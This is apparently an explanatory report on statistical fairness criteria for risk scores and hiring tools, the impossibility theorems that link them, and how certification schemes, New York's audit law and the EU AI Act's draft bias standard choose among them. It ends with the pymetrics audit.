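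Bargh and colleagues, who work at the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry, are concerned about how this affects Dutch practice. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights tells assessors of profiling systems to check whether the people selected are representative of the population. Bargh and colleagues prove that this check is the same as demographic parity. In their invented mortgage example, 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers repay on time. A bank selects 30% of each group, including 70% of those in each group who would repay on time. Its false positive rate is then 10% for experienced workers and 26% for young ones. They therefore urge assessors to examine base rates before insisting on equal selection rates. That advice is hard to follow in fraud detection, where an agency that investigates mainly high-scoring people does not know the base rates.

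A yes-or-no decision can satisfy both equal selection rates and predictive parity. The hiring tool could recommend 300 men and 300 women, and 240 of each would be qualified. But it would then have found 80% of the qualified women and only 48% of the qualified men. The tool could not also make its rejections equally reliable for men and women, because meeting all three criteria requires both groups to have the same share of qualified people.

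### The theorem for scores

Many tools give scores and leave the decision to someone else. For these, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 60%, 60% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
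- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions are the equivalent of equalized odds for scores. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction.

The proof is short. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people who have the outcome. Let x be the average score of unqualified applicants and y that of qualified applicants, and suppose both are the same for men and women. Dividing by the size of each group gives two equations:

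Men: 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

Women: 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so the system must predict perfectly, giving every unqualified applicant a score of 0% and every qualified applicant a score of 100%. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many other solutions.

The three-score tool described earlier shows how the criteria conflict. It is calibrated, but qualified men receive an average score of 79% and qualified women 64%. Unqualified men average 21% and unqualified women 16%. Qualified women therefore look like weaker candidates than qualified men on average, even though each score accurately reflects the chances of the people who receive it.

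Equal base rates make it possible to meet the three conditions but do not guarantee it. One way to meet them is to give everyone the same score, which is useless for choosing between applicants. The theorem also applies to models that use sex or ethnicity as an input, and to human judgement. An employer would face the same conflict if recruiters, rather than software, estimated each applicant's chances.

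Another exception can arise when there are more than two possible outcomes. Grazioso and colleagues show that equal selection rates and equalized odds can then coexist even if the groups differ. Suppose applicants are unqualified, qualified for a junior post or qualified for a senior one. Equal shares of men and women are unqualified, but more of the qualified men are suited to senior posts. A tool that recommends both kinds of qualified applicant at the same rates can satisfy both criteria, because the groups differ only in their mix of those two kinds. Grazioso and colleagues expect this to happen very rarely without deliberate intervention. They also prove that, under mild conditions, equal error rates and equally reliable predictions still conflict when there are more than two outcomes.

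### From the theorems to a case against certificates

These results can suggest that no certificate could ever establish that a system is fair. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A system is fair to two groups only if it has equal error rates and equally reliable predictions for both.
2. The groups have different base rates.
3. The system makes mistakes.
4. A system that makes mistakes cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable predictions when base rates differ.
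5. So the system is not fair, and a certificate that calls it fair is wrong.

Kleinberg and colleagues draw the weaker conclusion that, outside the exceptions, people can always criticise a set of risk scores as biased on some natural ground. They do not recommend one criterion over another. The stronger conclusion requires accepting every premise, and each is open to challenge.

### Base rates that reflect discrimination

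The measured difference in base rates may be wrong. COMPAS was tested against new criminal charges, but many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. If police catch a larger share of the offenders in one group, that group's base rate will look higher than it is.

Correcting the records can shrink the conflict. In the earlier example, the employer's records understate the women's base rate by 10 points. With corrected records, a tool with equalized odds and the same error rates as before would have a gap in selection rates of 6 points instead of 12. If the records understated the women's base rate by 20 points, the true base rates would be equal and the conflict would disappear.

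But a real difference can also result from discrimination. Perhaps fewer women are qualified because training courses turned them away. The employer still cannot satisfy every criterion today, because the theorems apply to the base rates whatever their cause. However, the injustice may be a good reason to prefer equal selection rates, and it weakens the employer's claim that unequal ones are harmless.

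A developer also cannot avoid the conflict by adjusting the data until the base rates match. In an experiment by Sariola and colleagues, described in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), resampling hiring data in this way appeared to produce parity on the usual measures, but data from an audit study, in which researchers compare how employers treat similar applicants, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

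### How close a tool can come

The premise that systems make mistakes is hard to deny, but some make very few. Suppose that, for each sex, a tool recommends 98% of qualified applicants, and 98% of the applicants it recommends are qualified. With the base rates in the hiring example, its false positive rates would be 2% for men and 0.9% for women. Few certifiers would refuse a certificate over a gap of about one percentage point, but the impact ratio would still be 0.60.

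Less accurate tools may also come close enough to meeting all the criteria. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, point out that the theorems concern exact equality, which practitioners rarely require. Depending on the use, a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 points in false positive rates may be acceptable. Their analysis and their experiments on five real datasets indicate that, if small differences are allowed, many models can have nearly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and PPV, even when base rates differ moderately. A developer who knows the base rates and the tolerated gaps can work out in advance whether such a model could exist.

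The hiring example needs a fairly wide margin because the base rates differ greatly, by 20 points. If the men's results stay the same, the smallest margin that works for all three measures is about 7 points. At that margin, the tool could find 87% of qualified women, have a false positive rate of 13% and be right about 74% of the women it recommends. A certifier who allowed only 5 points would have to fail it. The calculation shows only that these figures are consistent with each other. To achieve them, the developer would need better information about the women than the original tool had.

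Equal accuracy is easier to combine with equal error rates than PPV is. Bell and colleagues use the relation

accuracy = TPR × p + (1 − FPR) × (1 − p)

If a tool rejects qualified people at the same rate as it selects unqualified ones, its accuracy does not depend on the share of applicants who are qualified. The original hiring tool is therefore equally accurate for men and women, although equal accuracy is a weak requirement.

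Bell and colleagues also found that the criteria can be easier to meet when places are limited. Suppose the employer has 120 interview slots and the tool recommends 75 men, 60 of them qualified, and 45 women, 36 of them qualified. It has then recommended 12% of the qualified people of each sex, and 80% of its recommendations are qualified in both groups. It has also recommended 3% of the unqualified men and 1.3% of the unqualified women, so the false positive rates differ by less than 2 percentage points.

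This result depends on measuring the gap by subtraction. An unqualified man is still 2.3 times as likely as an unqualified woman to be recommended, the same ratio as in the less selective version with equally reliable recommendations. Where a false positive means jail or a fraud investigation, that ratio may matter more than the difference in points. A certifier can make the same tool pass or fail by switching between differences and ratios, so any tolerance has to be defined in terms of one or the other.

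Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. As the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, the data must come closer to equal base rates or perfect prediction. Bell and colleagues' findings are consistent with this, because they study margins large enough that the criteria can sometimes be met together without the data being close to either condition.

Matsui Smola and Smola provide a simple limit for the conflict between error rates and selection rates. For a yes-or-no decision, it can be written as

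gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates ≥ |p₁ − p₂| × |TPR − FPR|

where the larger gap in error rates is whichever is bigger, the gap in TPR or the gap in FPR, and the right-hand side can use either group's rates. For a tool as accurate as the one in the example, the two gaps must add up to at least 12 points. A certifier who allowed 5 points for each would be asking for the impossible, but one who allowed 6 would not. The tool could meet that standard by finding 86% of the qualified women and selecting 26% of the unqualified ones. Its selection rate for women would be 44%, 6 points below the men's.

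### Hedden's coins

In 2021 the philosopher Brian Hedden challenged the premise that fairness requires both equal error rates and equally reliable predictions, arguing that most statistical criteria are not requirements of fairness at all. He imagined people in two rooms, each holding a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm predicts how each coin will land by reading its label, which is the best possible evidence about that person, and ignores which room the person is in. Hedden says that such an algorithm is perfectly fair.

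Suppose room A has 12 coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 with a 12.5% chance. Room B has 10 coins with a 60% chance and 10 with a 40% chance. The algorithm predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%. The table shows the results to expect on average.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins landing heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Tails wrongly predicted as heads | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
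| Heads wrongly predicted as tails | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Predictions of heads that are right | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

The algorithm fails equalized odds and predictive parity, even though the base rates are equal. If it treats everyone fairly, neither criterion can be necessary for fairness. The scores are still calibrated, since coins labelled 75% land heads 75% of the time in every room. Hedden concludes that, of the usual criteria, only calibration within groups might be necessary for fairness. If he is right, the theorems do not show that fairness is impossible, because a system can be calibrated whatever the base rates are.

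Eleonora Viganò and colleagues replied in 2022 that people differ from coins. A coin's label gives that coin's own chance, and there is nothing more to learn about it, whereas a hiring tool scores an applicant on how other people with similar records turned out. A capable woman may be rejected because the tool lacks information that would distinguish her from weaker applicants and that the employer could perhaps have collected. This fits the argument of Hardt and colleagues that equalized odds puts the burden of poor predictions on the organisation that can improve them.

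The people in room B also have no history of being kept out of schools or jobs, so a higher error rate there does not add to an earlier disadvantage. The philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that a model can be open to moral criticism just because it performs worse for a systematically disadvantaged group.

The coin example is a strong objection to the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates. It is a weaker objection to the view that unequal error rates are unfair in particular circumstances, such as when a developer neglected to collect good data on women. Even if fairness requires calibration, calibration isn't enough, because the bank that scored people by postcode to avoid lending to Black applicants had calibrated scores.

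In 2022, Benjamin Eva proposed a different criterion, base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. Calibrated scores always meet this condition, but so do some uncalibrated scores. Matsui Smola and Smola cite a 2024 theorem by Stewart and colleagues showing that this weaker condition is also incompatible with equal error rates when base rates differ.

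### Passing every test on a list

Matsui Smola and Smola also argue, on separate grounds, that passing a list of tests does not prove a system fair. Their main theorem is that if two groups differ in their data, then for any finite list of criteria that a system has passed, there is another criterion that it fails. This result does not depend on unequal base rates or on any conflict between criteria.

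Most group criteria compare an average between two groups, such as the average of a variable that is 1 for people the tool selects and 0 for everyone else. The whole difference between the groups' data can be drawn as an arrow in a space with very many dimensions, and each criterion checks whether the arrow extends at all in one particular direction. A system passes every test on the list if the arrow is at right angles to all the directions tested. But unless the groups' data are identical, the arrow has some length, so the system would fail a criterion that tested the arrow's own direction.

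In the earlier example of four equal groups, separate comparisons by sex and by race missed the low selection rate of Black women. An auditor who also compared combinations of sex and race could then find a gap between older and younger Black women.

In practice, a few well-chosen criteria may detect nearly all of the difference between groups. Matsui Smola and Smola measured how much remained undetected in three datasets. In the COMPAS data, the remainder was too small to measure after only two criteria. However, these were the mathematically best criteria for that dataset, not the familiar ones that certifiers use.

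The theorem also relies on a very demanding idea of fairness, in which any difference between the groups' data is a potential violation. If male applicants live slightly further from the office than female applicants, that difference will count against the hiring tool under some criterion, but few people would call the tool unfair for that reason. A certifier who can say which differences matter has an easier task. Matsui Smola and Smola note that d tests are enough to certify every criterion that is a weighted sum of d chosen features.

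## How certification schemes choose among the criteria

When base rates differ, a tool that makes mistakes cannot satisfy every criterion, so the designers of a certification scheme must decide which gaps matter. Some schemes leave this decision to the developer and check only how the developer made it. Others combine several metrics into one score. New York's bias audit law prescribes a single metric, and the European Union is drafting a standard that would require a system's provider to choose a metric and justify the choice. The ACPR (2026), which supervises French banks and insurers, says that choosing a metric means balancing fairness, performance and inclusion, and that this balance "should be made explicit".

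### Certifying the process

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and checks by which an organisation runs its work. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, the European draft of the same text, states that the standard covers establishing, implementing, maintaining and continually improving such a system. The certificate therefore applies to the organisation and not to any particular model.

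To obtain it, an organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, decide how to control those risks, and keep records. The organisation may leave out a control on the standard's list if it explains why. The assessor reads the documents, interviews staff and checks whether they follow the procedures. For the invented hiring tool, the evidence might include an impact assessment that lists women as a group at risk, minutes of the meeting where the developer chose equal opportunity as the metric, and a test report. The women's impact ratio of 0.76 would not by itself disqualify the developer. A competitor that had chosen demographic parity could hold the same certificate.

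More detailed guidance also leaves the choice of metric open. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), also known as TR 24027, describes several metrics, including demographic parity and equalized odds. According to Smith's *Operationalising AI bias standards* (2023), TR 24027 also defines 23 types of bias and describes ways to assess and treat them. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements.

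A related document, TS 12791, covers the treatment of bias in models that sort people into classes or predict a number. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it in November 2024 as *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024). *Standardised bias?*, an article in Internet Policy Review, stresses that it is a technical specification and not a full standard. An assessor can use these documents to question a developer who overlooked a known source of bias, but not to insist on a particular metric.

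IEEE CertifAIEd, a programme run by the engineering association IEEE, assesses individual systems against separate criteria for algorithmic bias, transparency, accountability and privacy. The assessor establishes what the system does and whom it could harm, then selects the requirements that apply and examines the evidence for each. Much of this evidence concerns what the developer and operator have done about bias, so this result also depends on a metric the assessor has not prescribed.

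ForHumanity, a non-profit organisation that writes audit criteria, has a scheme for hiring tools covered by New York's law. The scheme takes the impact ratio from the law and adds requirements for how an organisation governs the tool. ForHumanity words the criteria so that an auditor can answer each with yes or no, which leaves less room for a lenient reading. However, an auditor can confirm that a committee approved a tolerance without knowing whether the tolerance was reasonable.

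Examining the process can uncover faults that a test of outputs would miss. An assessor could have asked DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, why it chose its three risk factors and discovered, without any data on students' ethnic origin, that it had no objective justification for them. Without such data, however, the assessor could not have measured how much the factors harmed students with a migration background.

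### Combining metrics into one score

A company that buys screening software may not know what to make of five metrics. Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022), in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*, propose reducing them to one number that buyers can compare. The assessor first calculates a bias index for each protected trait, such as sex:

bias index = √(sum of (metric − ideal value)² ÷ number of metrics)

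The ideal value is 0 for a metric that subtracts one group's rate from another's and 1 for a metric that divides them. The assessor then combines the traits:

fairness score = 1 − √(sum of (bias index)² ÷ number of traits)

A perfect score is 1. Agarwal and colleagues regard a system as fair if it scores at least 0.9, though they would let the tolerance vary with how the system is used.

They use five metrics. Two describe the training data: the difference between the shares of women and men with a favourable label, and the ratio of those shares. The other three describe the model's decisions: the gap in true positive rates, the gap in false positive rates, and the average of those two gaps.

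Suppose the hiring tool's training data had the same base rates as its applicants, 30% for women and 50% for men. The difference is −0.20 and the ratio is 0.60. The other three metrics are 0, because the tool satisfies equalized odds. Sex is the only trait tested, so

bias index = √((0.20² + 0.40² + 0² + 0² + 0²) ÷ 5) = 0.20

and the fairness score is 0.80, which fails.

An assessor might instead calculate the first two metrics from the tool's recommendations, as New York's auditors do. The difference is then −0.12, the ratio is 0.76 and the score rises to 0.88. The table shows both calculations for the three versions of the tool compared in the previous section, a tool that makes no mistakes, and a lottery that gives everyone the same chance.

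| Tool | Score using training labels | Score using recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates (the original tool) | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Equally reliable recommendations | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Equal selection rates | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| No mistakes | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Lottery for everyone | 0.80 | 1.00 |

If the metrics are calculated from training labels, as in the paper, the perfect tool and the lottery get the same score. The first two metrics then describe the employer's records, so the developer cannot raise the score above 0.80 by improving the tool's decisions. If the metrics are calculated from the tool's recommendations, the lottery gets the maximum score. The only other version that passes is the one with equal selection rates, and its recommendations of women are right 48% of the time.

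The version with equal selection rates scores lowest in the first column but higher than the other two imperfect versions in the second. Whoever chooses how to calculate the score therefore decides which kind of fairness ranks higher. A buyer who sees only "0.91" would not know that anyone had made this choice. The formula also counts some gaps more than once, since the difference and the ratio measure the same disparity, and it leaves out predictive parity.

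The paper's experiments show how an average can mislead. Agarwal and colleagues trained a model on a German dataset of borrowers, then balanced the data by sex and trained it again. The score rose from 0.896 to 0.914, just above the pass mark. But the gap in true positive rates grew from 6.8 to 8.9 percentage points, and the gap in false positive rates from 13.3 to 16.7. The score improved because the balanced training data now met the first two metrics perfectly. The two error gaps also now had opposite signs, so they partly cancelled out in the fifth metric. The dataset is small, so chance may explain some of the change.

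Averaging across traits creates a similar problem. In one experiment on American census data, the bias index was 0.16 for race, 0.07 for sex and 0.06 for marital status, which gave a score of 0.891. If the assessor had added a fourth trait on which the model showed no bias, the score would have risen to 0.905 and the system would have passed, even though its treatment of people had not changed.

The full procedure also compares each metric with a tolerance band of 10% and reports a bias index for each trait, so an assessor who followed it would notice these problems, but someone who saw only the score would not. The procedure also allows a developer to withhold its training data. The assessor then skips the first two metrics and says so on the certificate. The hiring tool would score 1.00 instead of 0.80 without those metrics, so its developer would gain by withholding the data.

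Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that combining metrics can involve trade-offs, and that someone could manipulate the score by choosing which groups to call privileged. The score is most useful for comparing successive versions of one system on the same metrics and traits. It is much less suitable as a pass mark. Averaging works well when measurements are imperfect readings of the same quantity, but these metrics represent competing demands, and a good result on one does not compensate the people harmed by a bad result on another.

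*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for researchers on EU-funded projects that rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each fundamental right on a four-level scale, without numeric scores or averaging across rights. A serious risk of discrimination therefore remains visible even if the system protects privacy well.

India's government-run Telecommunication Engineering Centre issued a national standard for rating the fairness of AI systems, TEC 57050, in 2023. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes it as covering assessment, rating and certification. The 2022 proposal's lead author worked at the Centre, but the standard may not use the proposal's formulas, so a buyer should ask for the metrics behind any rating.

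### Fixing one metric by law

New York City's law requires the impact ratio for every hiring tool it covers, so a vendor cannot switch to another metric after a poor result. Readers can recalculate the ratio from the published counts. The city set the metric in public rules that job seekers and employers could comment on.

The disadvantage of requiring a single metric is that everyone must use it even where it is a poor guide, such as when the impact ratio is applied to a hiring tool that makes no mistakes. New York limited this problem by not setting a minimum ratio. If it had required at least 0.8, some developers would have had a reason to make their tools less accurate. A single metric is also easier to defend in a law about hiring and promotion than in one that also covers policing and school admissions, because a false positive in hiring means an interview, while one in policing may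 mean an investigation.

### The bias duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies to a much wider range of decisions. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and training
- employment
- essential services, including welfare benefits, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
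- courts and democratic processes

The employment entry includes systems that place targeted job advertisements and systems that filter applications. The Act could therefore cover the kind of ad delivery that Global Witness tested on Facebook, which New York's law appears to leave out.

Article 10 requires the provider of a high-risk system to examine its training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination or harm people's fundamental rights. The provider must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. Article 10 does not specify a metric or a maximum gap. *Standardised bias?* points out that the article leaves these details to the standards bodies.

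Providers of most systems in Annex III may carry out their own conformity assessment, which the Act calls internal control. It has three steps:

1. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It compares the system's technical documentation with the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 10.
3. It confirms that the way it designed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation.

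The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, the symbol found on toys and electrical goods. On a hiring tool, the mark would mean that the developer had declared conformity itself, without an outside certificate. The main exception is biometrics, where the provider needs an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless it has fully applied the relevant standards.

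A provider can also conclude that a system in one of the eight areas is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people, so a tool that scores applicants on their careers should not qualify.

The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Rijo reports that the separate checks required of some organisations that use such systems begin on the same day.

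### What a harmonised standard does

The European Commission explained the role of standards in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the cited standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat it as complying with the requirements the standard covers.

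Companies don't have to use the standard, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply. The presumption applies only to the AI Act. A woman turned down by a tool that conforms to the standard could still sue under equality law, and the employer would have to justify the disadvantage.

The first standard for the AI Act, on quality management, appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Napolitano. The Commission had earlier decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve this purpose because its objective and its definition of risk differ from the Act's. ISO usually defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A developer could therefore run its business well under the international standard while giving too little weight to the applicants its tool rejects.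 The Commission also expects standards for the Act to set requirements for the product, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 mostly sets them for the organisation.

### The draft standard on bias

The European standard on bias, prEN 18283, has been open for public comment since October 2026. As Napolitano describes the draft, it acknowledges that providers cannot optimise every metric at once and tells them how to make and record a choice:

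1. The provider identifies the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes sex, race and ethnic origin.
2. It chooses a metric for each risk and justifies the choice.
3. It fixes its tolerances before testing.
4. It tests the data and the system's output.
5. It records all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation.

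For the hiring tool, the part of the profile concerning women might look like this, with invented tolerances.

| Risk | Metric | Tolerance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool overlooks qualified women | Gap in true positive rates | 5 points | 0 points, passes |
| Fewer women reach the interview | Impact ratio | At least 0.80 | 0.76, fails |
| Employers learn to distrust recommendations of women | Gap in predictive parity | 10 points | 17 points, fails |

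A developer who listed only the first risk would pass. Whether the standard prevents this depends on how closely anyone examines the justification. Fixing the tolerances in advance helps, but developers usually test a model many times while building it and may know the result before they write the profile. A dated record filed with someone outside the company would make the rule easier to enforce.

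The draft also requires the provider to show that the system is acceptable. Suppose the provider tests the tool on 100 qualified men and 60 qualified women, and it recommends 80% of each. The measured gap is zero, but with so few people the true gap could plausibly be as large as 13 points in either direction. The tool would pass under a scheme that only required the test to find no significant gap. To show that the gap is below 5 points, the provider would need more data. The draft's requirement is therefore an improvement on schemes that make a small or careless test the easiest to pass.

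The standard recommends testing real-world outcomes but does not require it. A provider could therefore meet the standard without examining how recruiters use the tool's recommendations, even though staff decisions added to the discrimination at DUO.

The published scope of *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), from Germany's standards body DIN, includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. What counts as unwanted therefore depends partly on what the companies have specified. The scope adds that this is to be understood in the context of the AI Act, which should prevent a provider from declaring that it does not mind a bias against women. But the wording still makes it important for someone other than the provider to read the specification.

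### Self-assessment and the independence of assessors

Napolitano objects that most high-risk systems will reach the market without an external audit. The provider chooses the metric, the tolerance and the test data, and can make a questionable choice of each without writing anything false.

Supporters of self-assessment can reply that European product law has relied on it for decades and that the authorities can inspect the documentation later. A company that breaches the duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, far more than for a violation in New York. National equality bodies can also request the documentation. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), a guide from Equinet, the network of these bodies, covers their powers and the bias information in the technical file.

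These safeguards depend on authorities having the staff to use them, because heavy fines will not deter a provider that expects nobody to read its bias profile. New York's department missed most of the potential violations that the state's auditors later found in the same audits.

New York's experience also shows that requiring an independent auditor is not enough, since at least one published audit there used random scores. The client still selects and pays the auditor, so a firm known for failing the systems it audits may soon lose most of its clients.

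Certification schemes try to limit this conflict of interest. ForHumanity separates auditing from advice so that auditors do not judge work they were paid to help with. Bodies that certify management systems face similar restrictions on consultancy, and national accreditation bodies check that they comply. Notified bodies under the AI Act must be independent of the providers they assess. Under all these rules, a client can still choose a more lenient assessor next time. A regulator could limit this by assigning assessors itself or by having a second assessor repeat a sample of the tests.

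The case for some outside testing is strong in hiring and credit, where a poor choice of metric can affect thousands of people who will never learn of it. Inspectors who checked bias profiles at random and could rerun the tests would give providers a reason to be careful, at a lower cost than auditing every product.

### Who gets to see the choice of metric

The bias profile will go to the authorities, not the public. Napolitano notes that people affected by automated decisions have some rights to an explanation, but no right to know in advance which fairness objective the provider chose, what biases it found or how large a gap it considers acceptable. An applicant rejected by the hiring tool could not find out that its developer had tested the true positive rate and ignored the impact ratio.

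Court cases cannot fully make up for this. The Court of Justice of the EU considered the credit scores of the German company SCHUFA only because someone who had been refused credit brought a challenge. A rejected job applicant seldom has enough information to bring one.

Providers have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. The technical file can contain trade secrets, and a published description of the test data could help a competitor or reveal personal information. But these reasons do not apply to the name of a metric, the tolerance and the measured gap. New York already requires employers to publish group sizes and impact ratios, which reveal very little about how a model works. The AI Act requires providers to give the organisations that buy their systems instructions for use that cover, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups. An employer could therefore pass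 some of this information on to applicants, though it may prefer not to publish an unfavourable figure.

### How open the drafting is

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the EU makes its AI standards. It argued that large technology companies dominate the work and that the public has a right to know whom the experts represent, because the standards have legal effect and concern fundamental rights.

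The European Commission confirmed many of the facts behind the complaint. The bodies' working documents are confidential. Under their code of conduct, participants may not reveal other participants' identities or affiliations unless those people agree or the information is already in official minutes. The online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not the expert's employer, and the Commission said it holds no documents listing these affiliations.

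The Commission disputed the conclusion, however. According to a questionnaire sent out in March 2025, more than half of the experts on the committee came from civil society, public authorities and universities or were independent. Equinet takes part, as does Algorithm Audit, the non-profit that studied DUO. The Commission also argued that companies will be the main users of the standards and have technical knowledge the committee needs. The questionnaire is weak evidence about influence, because a count of members does not show who has time to write the text. The EU gives the European Trade Union Confederation an average of €366,000 a year for all its work on standards, of which AI is only a part.

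Delays have put further pressure on participation. CEN-CENELEC announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a small group of experts already active in the work would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The trade union confederation ETUC (2025) adds in a newsletter that the bodies may publish a standard without a formal vote if the vote at the public comment stage is favourable. The current consultation on the bias standard may therefore be outsiders' last chance to change the text.

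The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision dated 25 November, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it meaningfully reviews standards before approving them. But she stressed the importance of transparency and suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more of it.

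The decision clears the Commission of breaching its duties, but it does not show that the process is open enough. The Court of Justice held in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission reads this as applying only after it has cited a standard, because drafts have no legal effect. That may be correct in law, but the committee has already made its choices by the time a standard is cited.

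### Value judgements in technical committees

A working group on "engineering aspects" is responsible for the bias standard. Engineers can say how to measure a true positive rate, but they have no special authority to decide how many more qualified women than men a hiring tool may reject. That decision is partly moral and partly legal. Equinet's guide has a section on whether standards will determine when AI is too biased.

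The committee has avoided some questions that it felt unable to answer. Davenport writes in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* that the working group he convenes did not standardise the Act's conditions for using sensitive data to detect bias, partly because the committee lacked specific knowledge and partly because phrases such as "strictly necessary" are hard to standardise.

The draft bias standard similarly leaves the choice of metric to the provider. This answers the complaint that engineers are deciding what is fair, but companies decide instead. If the Commission cites the standard, one developer could allow a 2-point gap in true positive rates and another a 10-point gap, and both could claim the presumption of conformity. The Commission's checklist for standards calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and for tests that others can reproduce. A test with a freely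 chosen tolerance could meet the requirement for reproducibility more easily than the one against arbitrary choices.

In defence of the draft, no single metric suits both credit and policing, and a requirement to give reasons is stricter than no requirement. Courts can still find discrimination in a system that meets the standard. EU countries and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard that falls short of the law. The Commission can also write its own specifications, although it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to do so at that stage.

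The EU could also narrow the provider's freedom without imposing one metric everywhere. For each high-risk use, public authorities could set a default metric and a maximum tolerance, and providers would have to explain any departure from them. The default for hiring might be equal opportunity within 5 points, with the impact ratio also reported. This would leave room for unusual cases and give elected officials and equality bodies a part in a decision that the draft now assigns to companies.

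### How many systems hold a certificate

Nobody appears to have published a count of AI systems certified for fairness, either worldwide or under any of the schemes described here. Counting ISO/IEC 42001 certificates would not give this figure, because they cover organisations, and a certified company may sell several systems that make decisions about people, or none. The nearest substitute is the set of 116 New York audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, but those audits have no official pass mark. In Europe, no provider can yet claim a presumption of conformity for bias testing, because prEN 18283 is still a draft.

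## Which groups and which decisions are tested

Even when a scheme prescribes the metric, an assessor has to decide which decisions to count together and which groups to compare, and these choices can turn a pass into a fail. The best evidence comes from pymetrics, an American company whose hiring software passed an independent audit in 2020. Other researchers later examined its decisions job by job and found that many jobs failed the four-fifths rule for Black or Asian applicants.

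### The audit of pymetrics

pymetrics screens applicants with online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. To build a model for a job, it asks at least 50 of the employer's current staff to play the same games. The model learns how their play differs from that of other people and recommends applicants who play as the staff do. If most of the staff are white men, the model may learn habits of play that are more common among white men.

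pymetrics (2023) promises in a white paper to remove bias from every algorithm before an employer uses it. At the time of the audit, its data scientists tested each model on a reference group of earlier players who had stated their sex and ethnicity. The group typically contained more than 10,000 people, with equal numbers from each sex and ethnic category. If the model broke the four-fifths rule, the data scientists looked for another, and if they found none, they did not deploy one.

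A team from Northeastern University led by the computer scientist Christo Wilson checked this procedure in the summer of 2020. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), call their work a cooperative audit. pymetrics gave them source code, internal documents and the data from one completed project, but did not know which tests they would run. They investigated five questions:

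- Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? It did, for two sexes and five racial and ethnic categories.
- Do the models use sex or ethnicity as an input? They did not.
- Can a dishonest employer trick the system into approving a biased model? The team fed it manipulated staff data, but every biased model it produced failed the test.
- Can an employee of pymetrics skip the test? The software allowed this, but company rules required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.
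- Does the way pymetrics fills in missing game results distort the test? Some groups had more missing results than others, but other ways of filling them in did not change the verdict.

The researchers concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits of the audit. They had agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule or the choice of groups, and not to test combinations such as Black women. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance or how pymetrics checked its models once real applicants were using them.

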